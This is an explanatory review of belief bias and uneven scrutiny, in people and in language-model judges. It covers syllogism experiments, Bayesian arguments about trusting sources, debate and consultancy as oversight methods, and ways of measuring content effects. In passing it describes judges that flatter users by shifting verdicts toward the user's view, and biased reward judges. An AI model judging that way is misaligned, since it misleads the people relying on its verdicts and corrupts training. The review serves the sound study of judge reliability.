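# Belief bias and uneven scrutiny in language-model judges

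## Belief bias and uneven scrutiny in people, and why AI judges raise the question

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity or quality by how believable its conclusion is. Psychologists have tested people for it since the 1920s. Researchers and developers now use language models as judges, asking them which of two answers or two sides of a dispute is better. This raises the question of whether models show the same bias.

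Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students problems much like these two:

- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore some cigarettes are not addictive.

Most people accept the first argument and reject the second. Yet both have the same form (no A are B; some C are B; therefore some A are not C), which is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. A counterexample is easy to find for the argument that ends "some cigarettes are not addictive". If every cigarette were expensive and addictive, and coffee were addictive and cheap, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The same would happen with the other argument if the only addictive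 things were expensive cigarettes and the cheap cigarettes contained no nicotine. Hardly anyone looks for that case, because everyone already knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, 92% of students accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable, and 8% did when it was not.

Belief bias concerns the verdict on an argument. Someone shows it by calling the argument about addictive things valid and the one about cigarettes invalid, when either both are valid or neither is.

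Uneven scrutiny means searching harder for faults in arguments against what one believes than in arguments for it. A reader shows it by hunting for the coffee example but never thinking of the nicotine-free cigarettes. Psychologists also call it disconfirmation bias, and Edwards and Smith (1996) described it under that name in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*.

In biased assimilation, people interpret the same mixed evidence as support for whatever they already believed. The cigarette arguments contain no evidence to interpret, but we could add a hypothetical survey in which half the smokers who tried to quit managed it within a week and half relapsed. A reader who thinks cigarettes are addictive would treat the relapses as proof and attribute the successes to light smoking, while a reader who doubts it would treat the successes as proof and attribute the relapses to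 stress.

A prior belief is what a judge holds true before reading the argument. For a language model, it is the answer the model gives when asked directly, without being shown an argument. An argument is belief-consistent if its conclusion agrees with the prior belief and belief-inconsistent if it disagrees. A content effect is a change in the accuracy of logical judgments caused by what the sentences are about, while their logical form stays the same. Belief bias can produce a content effect, but so can familiarity. For example, a person may reason better about cigarettes than about As and Bs without caring what the argument concludes.

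### What psychologists found in people

Evans and colleagues wrote their problems into passages of about 80 words that read like current-affairs articles, on subjects such as police dogs and smoking. They told the students to assume everything in the passage was true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Across three experiments, the share of students who accepted the conclusion was as follows.

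| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Logic clearly affected the answers, but belief also had a large effect, especially when the argument was invalid. In the second experiment, believability raised acceptance by 53 percentage points for invalid arguments and 24 for valid ones. The instructions for the third experiment stressed that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but the bias persisted.

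Evans and colleagues suggested that people uncritically accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. That would make uneven scrutiny the cause of belief bias. They also suggested that students may examine all conclusions equally but not fully understand logical necessity. Since an invalid conclusion usually does not contradict the premises, these students may then feel free to go with what they believe.

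Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, tested the first explanation by measuring how long 48 undergraduates spent viewing each part of an argument. Masks on a computer screen hid the premises and the conclusion until a student clicked on them. If people check only what they disbelieve, they should spend longer on premises that lead to unbelievable conclusions. Instead, the students spent longer on the premises when belief and logic conflicted, although this difference was not statistically reliable for invalid arguments alone. Their verdicts still showed the usual bias. Stupple and Ball warn that their experiment may have lacked the power to detect an effect of belief alone on reading time. The results are therefore weak evidence that no such effect exists, but better evidence that a person's verdict doesn't show how much effort they put into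 it.

Researchers disagree about how belief affects people's judgments of validity. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) examines the claim that belief never changed how well people tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, and only seemed to because the statistical models were unsuitable. If the claim is right, a believable conclusion may simply make people more willing to call an argument valid, whether or not it is.

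Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, studied how people judge evidence rather than logic. From 151 surveyed Stanford undergraduates, they picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students first saw a card with the result, then read about the method and others' criticisms of it, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had done their job. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

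The appendix to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) sets out the original figures step by step. When students had seen only the result cards, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported shifting towards it after the favourable result and away from it after the unfavourable one. They diverged after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave them material for finding fault. Supporters then reported being more in favour after either study, and opponents more against.

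Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but that conclusion has not held up well. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and again found lopsided ratings, with gaps of about three points on how well the researchers had conducted each study. However, the original experiment had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. A person can rate a study as poorly conducted and still take some account of its result, so anyone who tests an AI judge should record the quality rating and the final decision separately.

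Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, measured effort more directly in two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, using arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer reading opposing arguments and, when asked for their thoughts, wrote more objections to them, while leaving supporting arguments largely unchallenged. So extra effort does appear with political convictions, even though Stupple and Ball did not find it with syllogisms. Among the students who knew least about politics, Taber and Lodge found little or no bias. A plausible reading is that people need knowledge to refute an argument, in which case knowing more does not protect them from bias. That would be a concern for language models, which have more such knowledge than any undergraduate.

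Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, studied claims on which people differ, such as that abortion should be legal. Participants rated how true each of eight claims was, then rated the quality of one argument about each. In the first two experiments, the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, and the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Agreement mattered about three times as much in the first experiment, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Deans-Browne and Singmann had put the ratio at about 2.5 in a conference paper the year before. The second experiment asked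 half the participants for their beliefs after the arguments instead of before, which made no difference.

The cleanest check is in their third experiment, where the researchers wrote muddled arguments on each topic that mixed evidence for and against. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences, but in a different order and with a different conclusion. Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their own leaning. The evidence in the two versions was practically identical, so its quality could not explain the difference.

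Follow-up work by the same group also found that belief affected ratings more than argument quality did, though the ratios were smaller. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 people to rate arguments on a six-point scale. Ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale and by 1.45 points between a good argument and an appeal to authority. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested 112 people and found a difference of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 points between good and muddled arguments. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, in which 840 British adults rated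 arguments about immigration.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the ratios. Each ratio compares the full range of belief, from "extremely false" to "extremely true", with the difference in quality between the good and bad arguments the researchers happened to write, so worse bad arguments would have made the ratio smaller. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also point out that an effect of belief doesn't have to be irrational.

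### Language-model judges, debate and consultancy

A language-model judge is a language model used to score, compare or decide between texts, arguments or answers. The prompt contains the material and usually some criteria, and the model writes out a score or a choice, often after several paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers use such judges to grade answers to questions that have no answer key, where human graders would be slow and expensive. Developers also use the judge's score as a reward in training, which adjusts another model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bias in grading makes a ranking misleading, but bias in a reward does more lasting damage because the model being trained learns to write what the judge already treats as true.

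Debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, is a method for overseeing AI systems on questions that the judge could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each can read and attack what the other has written. After a set number of rounds, the judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which answer is right. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. Debate should work if a false answer has weak points, an equally capable opponent finds them, and the judge can recognise them once they are pointed out, even if the judge would never have found them alone. In consultancy, the comparison method, one AI system argues without an opponent for an answer that the experimenter has assigned to it, right or wrong. The judge may be able to question the system before deciding. Researchers then compare how often judges reach the right answer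 under each method.

Uneven scrutiny matters in both consultancy and debate. In consultancy, only the judge looks for faults, so a consultant who argues for what the judge already believes may face very little scrutiny. In debate, each side has an opponent with a strong incentive to find faults, which should make the scrutiny more even. But the judge still decides how much weight each objection gets, and a judge who dismisses objections to the side it agrees with makes the scrutiny uneven again. The students in the death-penalty experiment saw criticisms of both studies and still rated the studies in line with their own opinions.

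A model judge can also go wrong through sycophancy, which is shifting an answer or verdict towards the view the user has expressed. A judge that calls an essay strong because the user said they agreed with it may have no settled answer of its own on the subject. To separate sycophancy from belief bias, experimenters sometimes induce a belief themselves, through the prompt, through a persona the model is told to adopt, or by altering its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. This lets them change what the judge believes without changing the arguments, which is much harder to do with people. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the team's next step was to try to manipulate participants' beliefs directly.

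### A judge with no stake

The hope that a machine would be fairer than a person rests on the idea that people judge badly when they have something to lose. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, quotes the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote in 1924 that people weigh evidence intelligently in a quarrel between strangers but not when they or their friends are involved. A language model has no friends, vote or career at stake, so if uneven scrutiny comes from people defending themselves and their own side, the model should examine both sides alike.

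Nickerson's review of the evidence casts doubt on that "if". A personal stake probably strengthens the bias, but people also favor hypotheses they have no stake in. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, the experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule that produced them. People tend to guess something like "successive even numbers" and then test the guess by proposing more successive even numbers. If the real rule is any three increasing numbers, every test gets a yes, and people never learn that their guess is wrong. They have no personal stake in even numbers, so the fault lies in how they search, and a machine could search the same way without any motive.

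A language model can also acquire the same habit through its training. It gains most of its abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote, and people argue at length against what they disbelieve while letting agreeable arguments pass. Such text contains far more objections to a flat earth than to a round one. A model trained on it may therefore find it easier to produce objections to an unpopular conclusion, regardless of the argument's quality. Developers then train the model further using human ratings, written principles or the scores of other models, which pushes it towards certain views, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the raters shared them. The resulting judge gains nothing if those views prevail, but it still favours an answer before it reads the argument, and experiments have to establish whether it then scrutinises both sides equally.

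## When a judge may use what it already believes

A judge can be right to favour an answer before reading the argument. A mathematician who receives a proof that 1 = 2 knows before reading it that it contains an error. Whether a prior belief may influence a verdict depends on what the judge has to decide, and the people asking often leave that unclear.

### Four questions about the same argument

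Someone who asks whether an argument is good may want to know whether it is valid, whether it is well argued, whether it will persuade people, or whether its conclusion is true.

Whether a judge believes an argument's conclusion has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. But a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a judge who is certain that the premises are true and the conclusion is false can call the argument invalid without checking its form. A true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid, because many invalid arguments have true conclusions.

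It is less clear when a judge may use its beliefs to assess whether an argument is well made. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, take three criteria from earlier psychologists: the reason should be acceptable in itself, it should support the claim, and the argument should deal with likely counterarguments. A judge needs knowledge of the subject to decide whether a reason is acceptable and which counterarguments matter, but it can decide whether the reason supports the claim without having a view on the claim. One of their examples of a bad argument is that television violence causes real violence because young viewers often talk about violent programmes while watching them. A judge can see that this reason is irrelevant to the claim, whatever it believes about television violence.

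A judge should use everything it knows, including its well-founded prior beliefs, when deciding whether an argument's conclusion is true. When predicting whether the argument will persuade, it has to consider what the audience believes, and its own beliefs help only if the audience shares them.

A weak argument for a true claim can rate well or badly depending on what the judge is asked to assess. An example is "Smoking causes lung cancer, because my grandfather smoked and died of it." The argument is invalid and badly made, since one death cannot establish a cause. But its conclusion is true, and most people already believe it, so the argument will change few minds and draw few objections. A judge asked only for a score out of ten could defend giving it a two or a nine.

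Suppose someone else argues that smoking prevents lung cancer, because their grandfather smoked and never got it. One man's history is equally weak support for either claim. A judge grading the arguments should therefore give both the same low mark, while a judge deciding what is true should accept one conclusion and reject the other. Many of the experiments on people used ratings of "quality" or "strength", which can be read either way. Wolfe and Kurby point out that such ratings can include how plausible the reason is as well as whether it supports the claim.

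The judge in a debate is deciding what is true, so it may use its prior belief. But the debate only helps if good arguments can correct that belief when it is wrong.

### The Bayesian defence of unequal ratings

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the old probability of a claim by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall. The psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) use it to argue that most research on motivated reasoning, including the work on biased assimilation, has not shown that people reason badly. Their defence of unequal ratings comes down to this:

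1. A judge usually cannot check the evidence itself and has to rely on someone's report of it.
2. The judge's prior belief sums up the evidence it met earlier.
3. Reliable sources report the truth more often than unreliable ones, so a report that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to have come from an unreliable source.
4. A judge that wants accurate beliefs should revise them by Bayes' rule, including its beliefs about sources.
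5. So the judge should trust a source less after an unwelcome report than after a welcome one.

The first premise fits the death-penalty experiment, in which students knew the two studies only from the experimenters' descriptions. For the fourth premise, Hahn and Harris cite results that connect Bayes' rule with accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Forecasts that break the laws of probability receive larger penalties than necessary, and updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule gives the lowest expected penalty.

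An example shows how large the effect on trust can be. A judge gives a claim, H, a probability of 0.9. Before hearing a source's report, the judge thinks the source is reliable with probability 0.7. A reliable source always reports correctly, while an unreliable one is equally likely to report that H is true or false. In 1,000 such cases, the judge should expect the following:

| Source and report | H is true | H is false |
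|---|---|---|
| Reliable, reports for H | 630 | 0 |
| Reliable, reports against H | 0 | 70 |
| Random, reports for H | 135 | 15 |
| Random, reports against H | 135 | 15 |

The source reports against H in 220 of these cases and is reliable in 70 of them. After such a report, the judge should lower its estimate of the source's reliability from 0.7 to 0.32. The source reports for H in 780 cases and is reliable in 630 of them, so after a report for H the estimate should rise to 0.81. The judge is therefore correct to rate the same source very differently depending on what it reported.

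The gap grows with the strength of the prior belief. If the judge had given H a prior of only 0.6, the two ratings would have been 0.65 and 0.74. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993), science graduate students similarly rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs. Practising scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception also preferred reports that agreed with them. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) says this effect was stronger among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists. An unequal rating is not in itself an error, so none of these results shows that the scientists made one.

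### Counting the prior belief twice

The judge still has to decide what to believe about H. H is true in 135 of the 220 cases with a contrary report, so the correct new probability is 0.61. A source that is reliable with probability 0.7 and otherwise guesses is right 85% of the time, so the judge can reach the same answer faster by treating the report as coming from a source with that accuracy. *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* describes this as the standard theory, though people in its laboratory experiment reacted less than they should have to sources of uncertain accuracy.

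A judge can go wrong by taking the two steps in sequence. It first lowers the source's reliability to 0.32, then uses that figure to update its original 0.9 belief in H, ending at 0.82 instead of 0.61. This counts the original belief twice, since the judge distrusted the source only because it already believed H. *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (Hsiaw and Cheng, 2016) calls this mistake pre-screening.

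The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose two independent sources, each reliable with probability 0.7, report in opposite directions. A correct judge that starts with a belief of 0.9 in H stays at 0.9 because the reports cancel out, though it now gives the source that agreed with it a reliability of 0.74 and the other 0.08. A judge that pre-screens each report rises to 0.976 if the contrary report comes first and to 0.987 if it comes second. A judge that started at 0.1 and made the same mistake would move just as far the other way. Hsiaw and Cheng predict both results: people who hear the same experts in a different order end up disagreeing, and differing first impressions of an expert's credibility lead to lasting disagreement.

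This also helps to explain what, if anything, the students in the death-penalty experiment did wrong. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord and colleagues objected that the students used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified rating it unevenly, which is double counting. They did not object to the uneven ratings themselves.

People can give lopsided ratings without making that mistake. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) asked 124 students to rate arguments on issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. On some issues the students read six arguments for one side, and on others they read three for each side. They rated arguments they agreed with more highly. But their opinions moved towards one-sided evidence whatever they had believed before, and mixed evidence did not drive their opinions further apart.

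### Objections to the defence

In the example, a contrary report is 5.7 times as likely if H is false as if H is true (0.85 divided by 0.15), whether a judge's initial probability for H is 0.9 or 0.1. Two judges who start at those values may disagree afterwards about H and about the source, but not about how strongly the report counts against H. Hahn and Harris reason that people with opposing views need not find a source's evidence equally strong, because they need not trust the source equally. That goes further than the example allows, since the judges could disagree about the report's strength only if they had reason to trust the source differently before the report, perhaps because of its record on other questions.

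The defence also depends on where the 0.9 came from. MacCoun calls the prior "an open door to personal bias", since a judge can reason perfectly from a belief it had no good reason to hold. Hu and Ho argue in *Common sense reasoning about credibility* that people need some shared knowledge as an anchor before they can rationally work out whether a source is credible. A judge that has checked a source on ten settled questions has such an anchor, but one that knows only that the source disagrees with it has little besides its own opinion. This is a particular worry with language models because a claim that appears a thousand times in the training text may have been copied from a single report. A model that treats the copies as separate evidence will be too confident before it starts judging.

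Hahn and Harris reply that a rule can be worth following even if it sometimes fails. They describe a simulation by Erik Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned from the world and from one another, and lost trust in agents whose claims surprised them. Some agents ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth. That result is reassuring for a population of independent judges, but less so if many developers use the same model, because all its copies start with the same beliefs and will tend to fail together.

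The defence is also limited in that it concerns reports, and a judge that can follow every step of an argument has less need to ask who wrote it. The source still matters somewhat, because the judge may miss an error, and a surprising conclusion is a reason to suspect that it has. This can justify checking unwelcome arguments more closely, as anyone would check a proof that 1 = 2. In a 1977 experiment that MacCoun describes, experts reviewed versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. Those who received unwelcome results were more likely to notice a real mistake that the experimenter had left in by accident, and that the other reviewers should have noticed too.

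Uneven scrutiny can mislead a judge when it adds up the faults it found. Most arguments have some weakness, so a judge that spends ten minutes on one side and one minute on the other will usually find more faults in the first, even if the two are equally good. A fair comparison has to account for the difference in effort.

A judge may also have good reason to demand more proof for one conclusion than for the other. In the formula MacCoun gives, a judge should accept a claim only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is the harm of wrongly accepting the claim divided by the combined harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly accepting H is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.8. The judge at 0.61 should then reject H, while the judge that reached 0.82 by double-counting would accept it. A high threshold justifies only a different yes-or-no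 verdict, not reading the same evidence as weaker.

### Motives and honest priors

Critics of the Bayesian defence suspect that many people who appeal to their prior beliefs are really protecting conclusions they like. This is very hard to establish. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, showed that, in a natural model of how motives distort belief, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such motive who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. Comparing how supporters and opponents respond to the same information therefore cannot reveal a motive. It can't rule one out either, even when the responses are compatible with Bayes' rule.

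An equation from Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, makes the difficulty easier to see. In slightly simplified form, a person's trust in a source after hearing a message is

log-odds after = log-odds before + evidence + φ × motive

The evidence term is the logarithm of the probability that a truthful source would send the message divided by the probability that a false source would. The last term is how much the person would like the message to be true, multiplied by their susceptibility to motivated reasoning, φ, which is zero for a perfect Bayesian. In most experiments nobody knows what the evidence term should be for a given person, so a sceptic can always attribute the effect of a motive to the evidence term instead.

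Thaler solved this by making the evidence term zero. About 1,000 Americans estimated figures on politically charged topics such as crime and climate change, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then saw a message that the true figure was higher, or that it was lower, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Since participants considered both possibilities equally likely, neither message gave them any evidence about whether the source was truthful. They still thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. A replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

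Messages like these are rare in ordinary life, so Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for a test that works with realistic material. They tested whether the order in which people receive information affects their final belief, which it should not do for a Bayesian. In the first study, people read about real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading reasons for and against. The order made no difference. In the second study, people had to argue for or against a proposal. People who had to defend the proposal said they would vote for it about 7% more often than people who had to attack it, and nearly 12% more often if they had known their side before reading the information. Having to argue seems to have mattered more than party loyalty, which is mildly encouraging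 for judges, since they only have to evaluate. But an order effect doesn't prove a motive, because it has other possible causes. Little and Nunnari acknowledge some, such as better memory for whatever comes first or last, and double counting also produces an order effect.

For a language-model judge, it may not matter whether the cause of an error counts as a motive. A judge that reaches 0.82 when it should reach 0.61 is wrong whether the cause was a preference for H or a calculation error. Hahn and Harris take the same view of people. They care about the distinction only if motivated and unmotivated errors affect accuracy differently.

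### What would show that a judge is biased

An experimenter therefore cannot show bias merely by finding that a judge prefers arguments it agrees with, or that two judges with different beliefs rate the same argument differently. Either result could come from legitimate use of prior beliefs, so the experiment has to rule out that explanation or measure how much of the result it accounts for.

One way to test for belief bias is to give an instruction that makes the belief irrelevant. Wolfe and Kurby told students to call an argument acceptable if the reason supported the claim and flawed if it didn't. The 40 students in their first experiment held firm views on whether spanking works as discipline and whether television violence causes real violence. They could tell supporting reasons from irrelevant ones equally well whether or not they agreed with the claim, but they called more arguments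 acceptable when they agreed. A second experiment with 118 students gave much the same result. The reasons were all acceptable in themselves, so distrust of the source doesn't justify the difference. Experimenters can test a model in a similar way by giving it a deliberately wrong reference answer and telling it to mark other answers against that.

Another way is to use a claim that is neither true nor false, such as one about a person the experimenters invented. The judge then has no prior evidence that would justify favouring one side. Koehler also used made-up issues, on which he first gave participants weak or strong beliefs. But if experimenters create a belief by providing background facts, those facts are evidence within the fiction, and a judge that relies on them may be behaving sensibly.

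When belief is relevant, the experimenter can measure the double count directly. Before showing the judge the report, the experimenter asks for its probability for H and its trust in the source, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the final probability should be and compares that with the judge's final answer. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final political beliefs with a benchmark of this kind. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark. This is more encouraging than Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable people were more biased, although analytic thinking and political knowledge are different things. The measurement should be easier with a language model, because an experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation, where earlier answers cannot influence later ones. But the method assumes that the probabilities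 a model states are the ones it acts on.

Hahn and Harris add that a tendency counts as a bias only if it persists across a wide range of cases and makes judgments less accurate than some available alternative. In the research on optimism they draw on, people seem optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common ones, so anyone who studied only the rare ones would wrongly conclude that people are optimistic in general. Tests of a model judge should likewise include strongly and weakly held beliefs, both true and false.

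In the example, under the squared penalty described earlier, a judge that moves to 0.61 after a contrary report has an expected penalty of 0.237, while one that moves only to 0.82 has an expected penalty of 0.281. Both still rate H as more likely than not, so an experimenter who recorded only which side each judge chose would see no difference between them.

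## Content effects when models judge logical validity

When a judge has to decide only whether an argument is valid, prior beliefs can't justify a biased verdict. The first tests for belief bias in language models used problems of this kind. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave models three logical tasks. They later gave the same kinds of problem to 985 people in the UK, and published the revised study in 2024.

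### The first comparison of models with people

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems because textbook ones might have appeared in the models' training data. They kept the logical form fixed and changed the subject matter, so that a problem agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it or used made-up words. The revised study tested five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The models did not write out any reasoning. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as its response.

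The easiest task required one step of reasoning. One problem began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offered two endings. The correct ending was that seas are smaller than puddles. The other was that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true in the real world but contradicts the premise. People and models mostly answered correctly, and content had no reliable effect on their accuracy. However, models were less confident, as measured by the gap between the top answer and the runner-up, when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge.

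Content effects were much larger when people and models judged whether syllogisms were valid. Every model, like the human participants, was more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Most of the effect came from believable conclusions, which people and models tended to call valid whether or not they followed. Logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. This asymmetry, which Evans and colleagues had also found in their students, was statistically reliable in people and in three of the models, but not in Chinchilla or the smaller PaLM 2, whose answers depended mainly on content for both kinds of conclusion. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla also called nearly every argument with made-up words valid, so a model can lean towards "valid" even when the conclusion is neither believable nor unbelievable.

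The third task was another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, since only a card with D on one side and something other than 3 on the other would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

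Lampinen and colleagues compared realistic rules, such as one about showing a passport before travelling abroad, with arbitrary ones linking plural words to positive emotions. All five models did better with the realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two. The human participants scored near chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones.

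This is a content effect but not belief bias, since the task has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. Familiarity may not fully explain it. The passport rule states an obligation, while the rule about plural words describes a pattern, and people may reason differently about obligations. Researchers still use the task to study how models handle obligations, as in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

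Some findings from these older models help explain later results. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not always show smaller content effects, and worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effects. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways training on text could produce them. Models may reproduce the mistakes people make in writing. Or they may learn to predict believable statements because most text contains them, which would produce content effects even if the training text contained no faulty syllogisms.

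### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is accuracy when belief and logic agree minus accuracy when they conflict. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, calculate the difference separately for valid and invalid arguments and take the average:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

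Each term is the model's accuracy on that kind of argument. An argument is plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 100 points if it entirely determines the verdict. Qwen3-14B, one of the models tested, answered without reasoning and correctly judged 97.3% of the valid plausible arguments but only 60.9% of the valid implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it scored 97.1% when the conclusion was implausible and 90.8% when it was plausible. The content effect is the average of the two gaps, 36.4 and 6.2 points, which is 21.3 points.

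Pooling the arguments instead can give a misleading result if the groups differ in size. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Half used made-up words, and the researchers counted those conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which belief and logic agreed were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 on which they conflicted. A program that answered "incorrect" every time would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points.

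The 28-point bias score for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a model trained to reason, is one of the paper's more striking results, but it is not evidence of belief bias. The model accepted only 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. A model that accepted valid and invalid arguments at the same rates, but ignored their content, would have scored about 30 on the paper's measure.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model's logical ability from its readiness to say "valid". Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, explain how it works. Each argument seems more or less strong to the judge, who says "valid" if the strength exceeds some threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart valid and invalid arguments lie on this scale. If *H* is the share of valid arguments that the judge calls valid, and *F* is the share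 of invalid ones, the standard formulas are

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative *c* means that the judge readily says "valid".

For Qwen3-14B, *H* is 0.973 and *F* is 0.092 when conclusions are plausible, which gives a *d′* of 3.3 and a *c* of −0.3. When conclusions are implausible, *H* is 0.609 and *F* is 0.029, so *d′* is 2.2 and *c* is 0.8. The model applied a stricter criterion to arguments with implausible conclusions, and it also seems to have been worse at telling which of them were valid. These figures are rough because the most extreme rates are each based on two or three mistakes.

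The formulas also assume that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in apparent strength. If they don't, a change in the criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the usual analyses of people's judgments had made this mistake, which began the dispute that Trippas and colleagues examined. Poddar and colleagues prefer plain accuracy because their models gave yes-or-no answers rather than confidence ratings. But a yes-or-no answer still depends on a threshold, so the problem remains even though it can't be detected from the data.

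A model's criterion, or how willing it is to give a particular answer, is easier to shift than its sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied signal detection to language models' judgments and tested changes meant to shift the criterion. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers weren't already at one extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity did so in only three. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a content effect measured with one wording may be larger or smaller with another.

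### The SemEval contest and its score

SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to content effects. Entrants built systems to judge the validity of syllogisms, some with irrelevant premises added, in English and eleven other languages. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

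The organisers ranked systems that judged validity by a combined score:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with an accuracy of 90 and a content effect of 10 scores 90 ÷ (1 + ln 11), or about 26. With an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 2, it scores 95 ÷ (1 + ln 3), or about 45. Almost all of the improvement comes from the smaller content effect, since raising accuracy alone to 95 would bring the score to about 28.

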